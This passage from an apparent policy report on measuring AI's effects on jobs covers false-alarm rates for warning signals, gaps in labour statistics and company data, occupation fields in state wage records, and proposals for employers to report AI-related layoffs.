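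Following nine signals increases the risk of a false alarm. If each had a 5 percent chance of crossing its level by accident in a given year, independently of the others, at least one would cross in 37 percent of years and two or more in 7 percent. A sensible rule would therefore be to start a review when one signal crosses and prepare aid when a second does. In a recession many of the signals would move together, so officials would also need to compare occupations exposed to AI with others before blaming AI.

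The rule should also name the official who has to respond. Good warnings came before the Somali famine of 2011, but they achieved little because nobody had a duty to act on them.

### Gaps in labour statistics

Official statistics were not designed to answer these questions. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, points to falling survey response rates, long publication lags and little detail about the tasks people do. The lack of task detail makes AI's effects especially hard to track. If a paralegal stops drafting contracts and spends the day checking AI's drafts, her occupation, employer and hours may all stay the same in the data. The change becomes visible only if her firm later decides it needs fewer paralegals.

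The household survey also cannot show AI exposure for graduates seeking their first job, the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest. The survey asks unemployed people about their last job, and researchers use the answer to decide whether they were exposed to AI. These graduates have no last job to report, so Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison cannot place them in either the exposed or the unexposed group. Fairlie and Wu avoid the problem by studying all recent graduates, but they cannot tell which occupations the unemployed ones were trying to enter.

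Companies have faster and more detailed data, though Lee warns that they collect it for business purposes and that it can be selective, expensive and hard to check. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, which may be why the gap among young workers is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with other companies' models, so its exposure measure would miss an insurer that automated its claims department with a competitor's software.

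Public records could fill some of these gaps. Employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter so that officials can calculate unemployment benefits, but in most states the reports do not include the worker's occupation. Adding it would let statisticians follow bookkeepers or translators from one job to the next, compare their pay before and after the move, and see who left work, all without a new survey. Employers would have to classify their staff, and states with old software would struggle to store the extra data. The records would still leave out freelancers.

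### Making employers report AI layoffs

Some politicians want employers to disclose when AI is the reason for a layoff. In 2025, New York added a question about automation to the form that larger employers must file before a mass layoff. In the first months, no employer reported automation as the cause. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports would also include jobs that employers decided not to fill because of AI, which layoff notices don't include.

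Such reports would arrive far sooner than the official count of displaced workers. But employers have reasons to give misleading answers. A company that fears bad publicity can call its layoffs a restructuring, while one that wants to impress investors can credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies have used AI as a scapegoat. Even an honest employer may not know the answer, as with the insurer that automated half its claims work in the same year it lost customers.

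Officials would get more reliable information by asking employers for facts they can count. An insurer, for example, could report that it had 40 adjusters in January and 28 in December, dismissed five, did not replace seven who left, and hired nobody under 25. It could report separately which parts of the work it had given to AI. Statisticians could then compare it with insurers that had not automated, and nobody at the company would have to decide which of the 12 job losses AI had caused.
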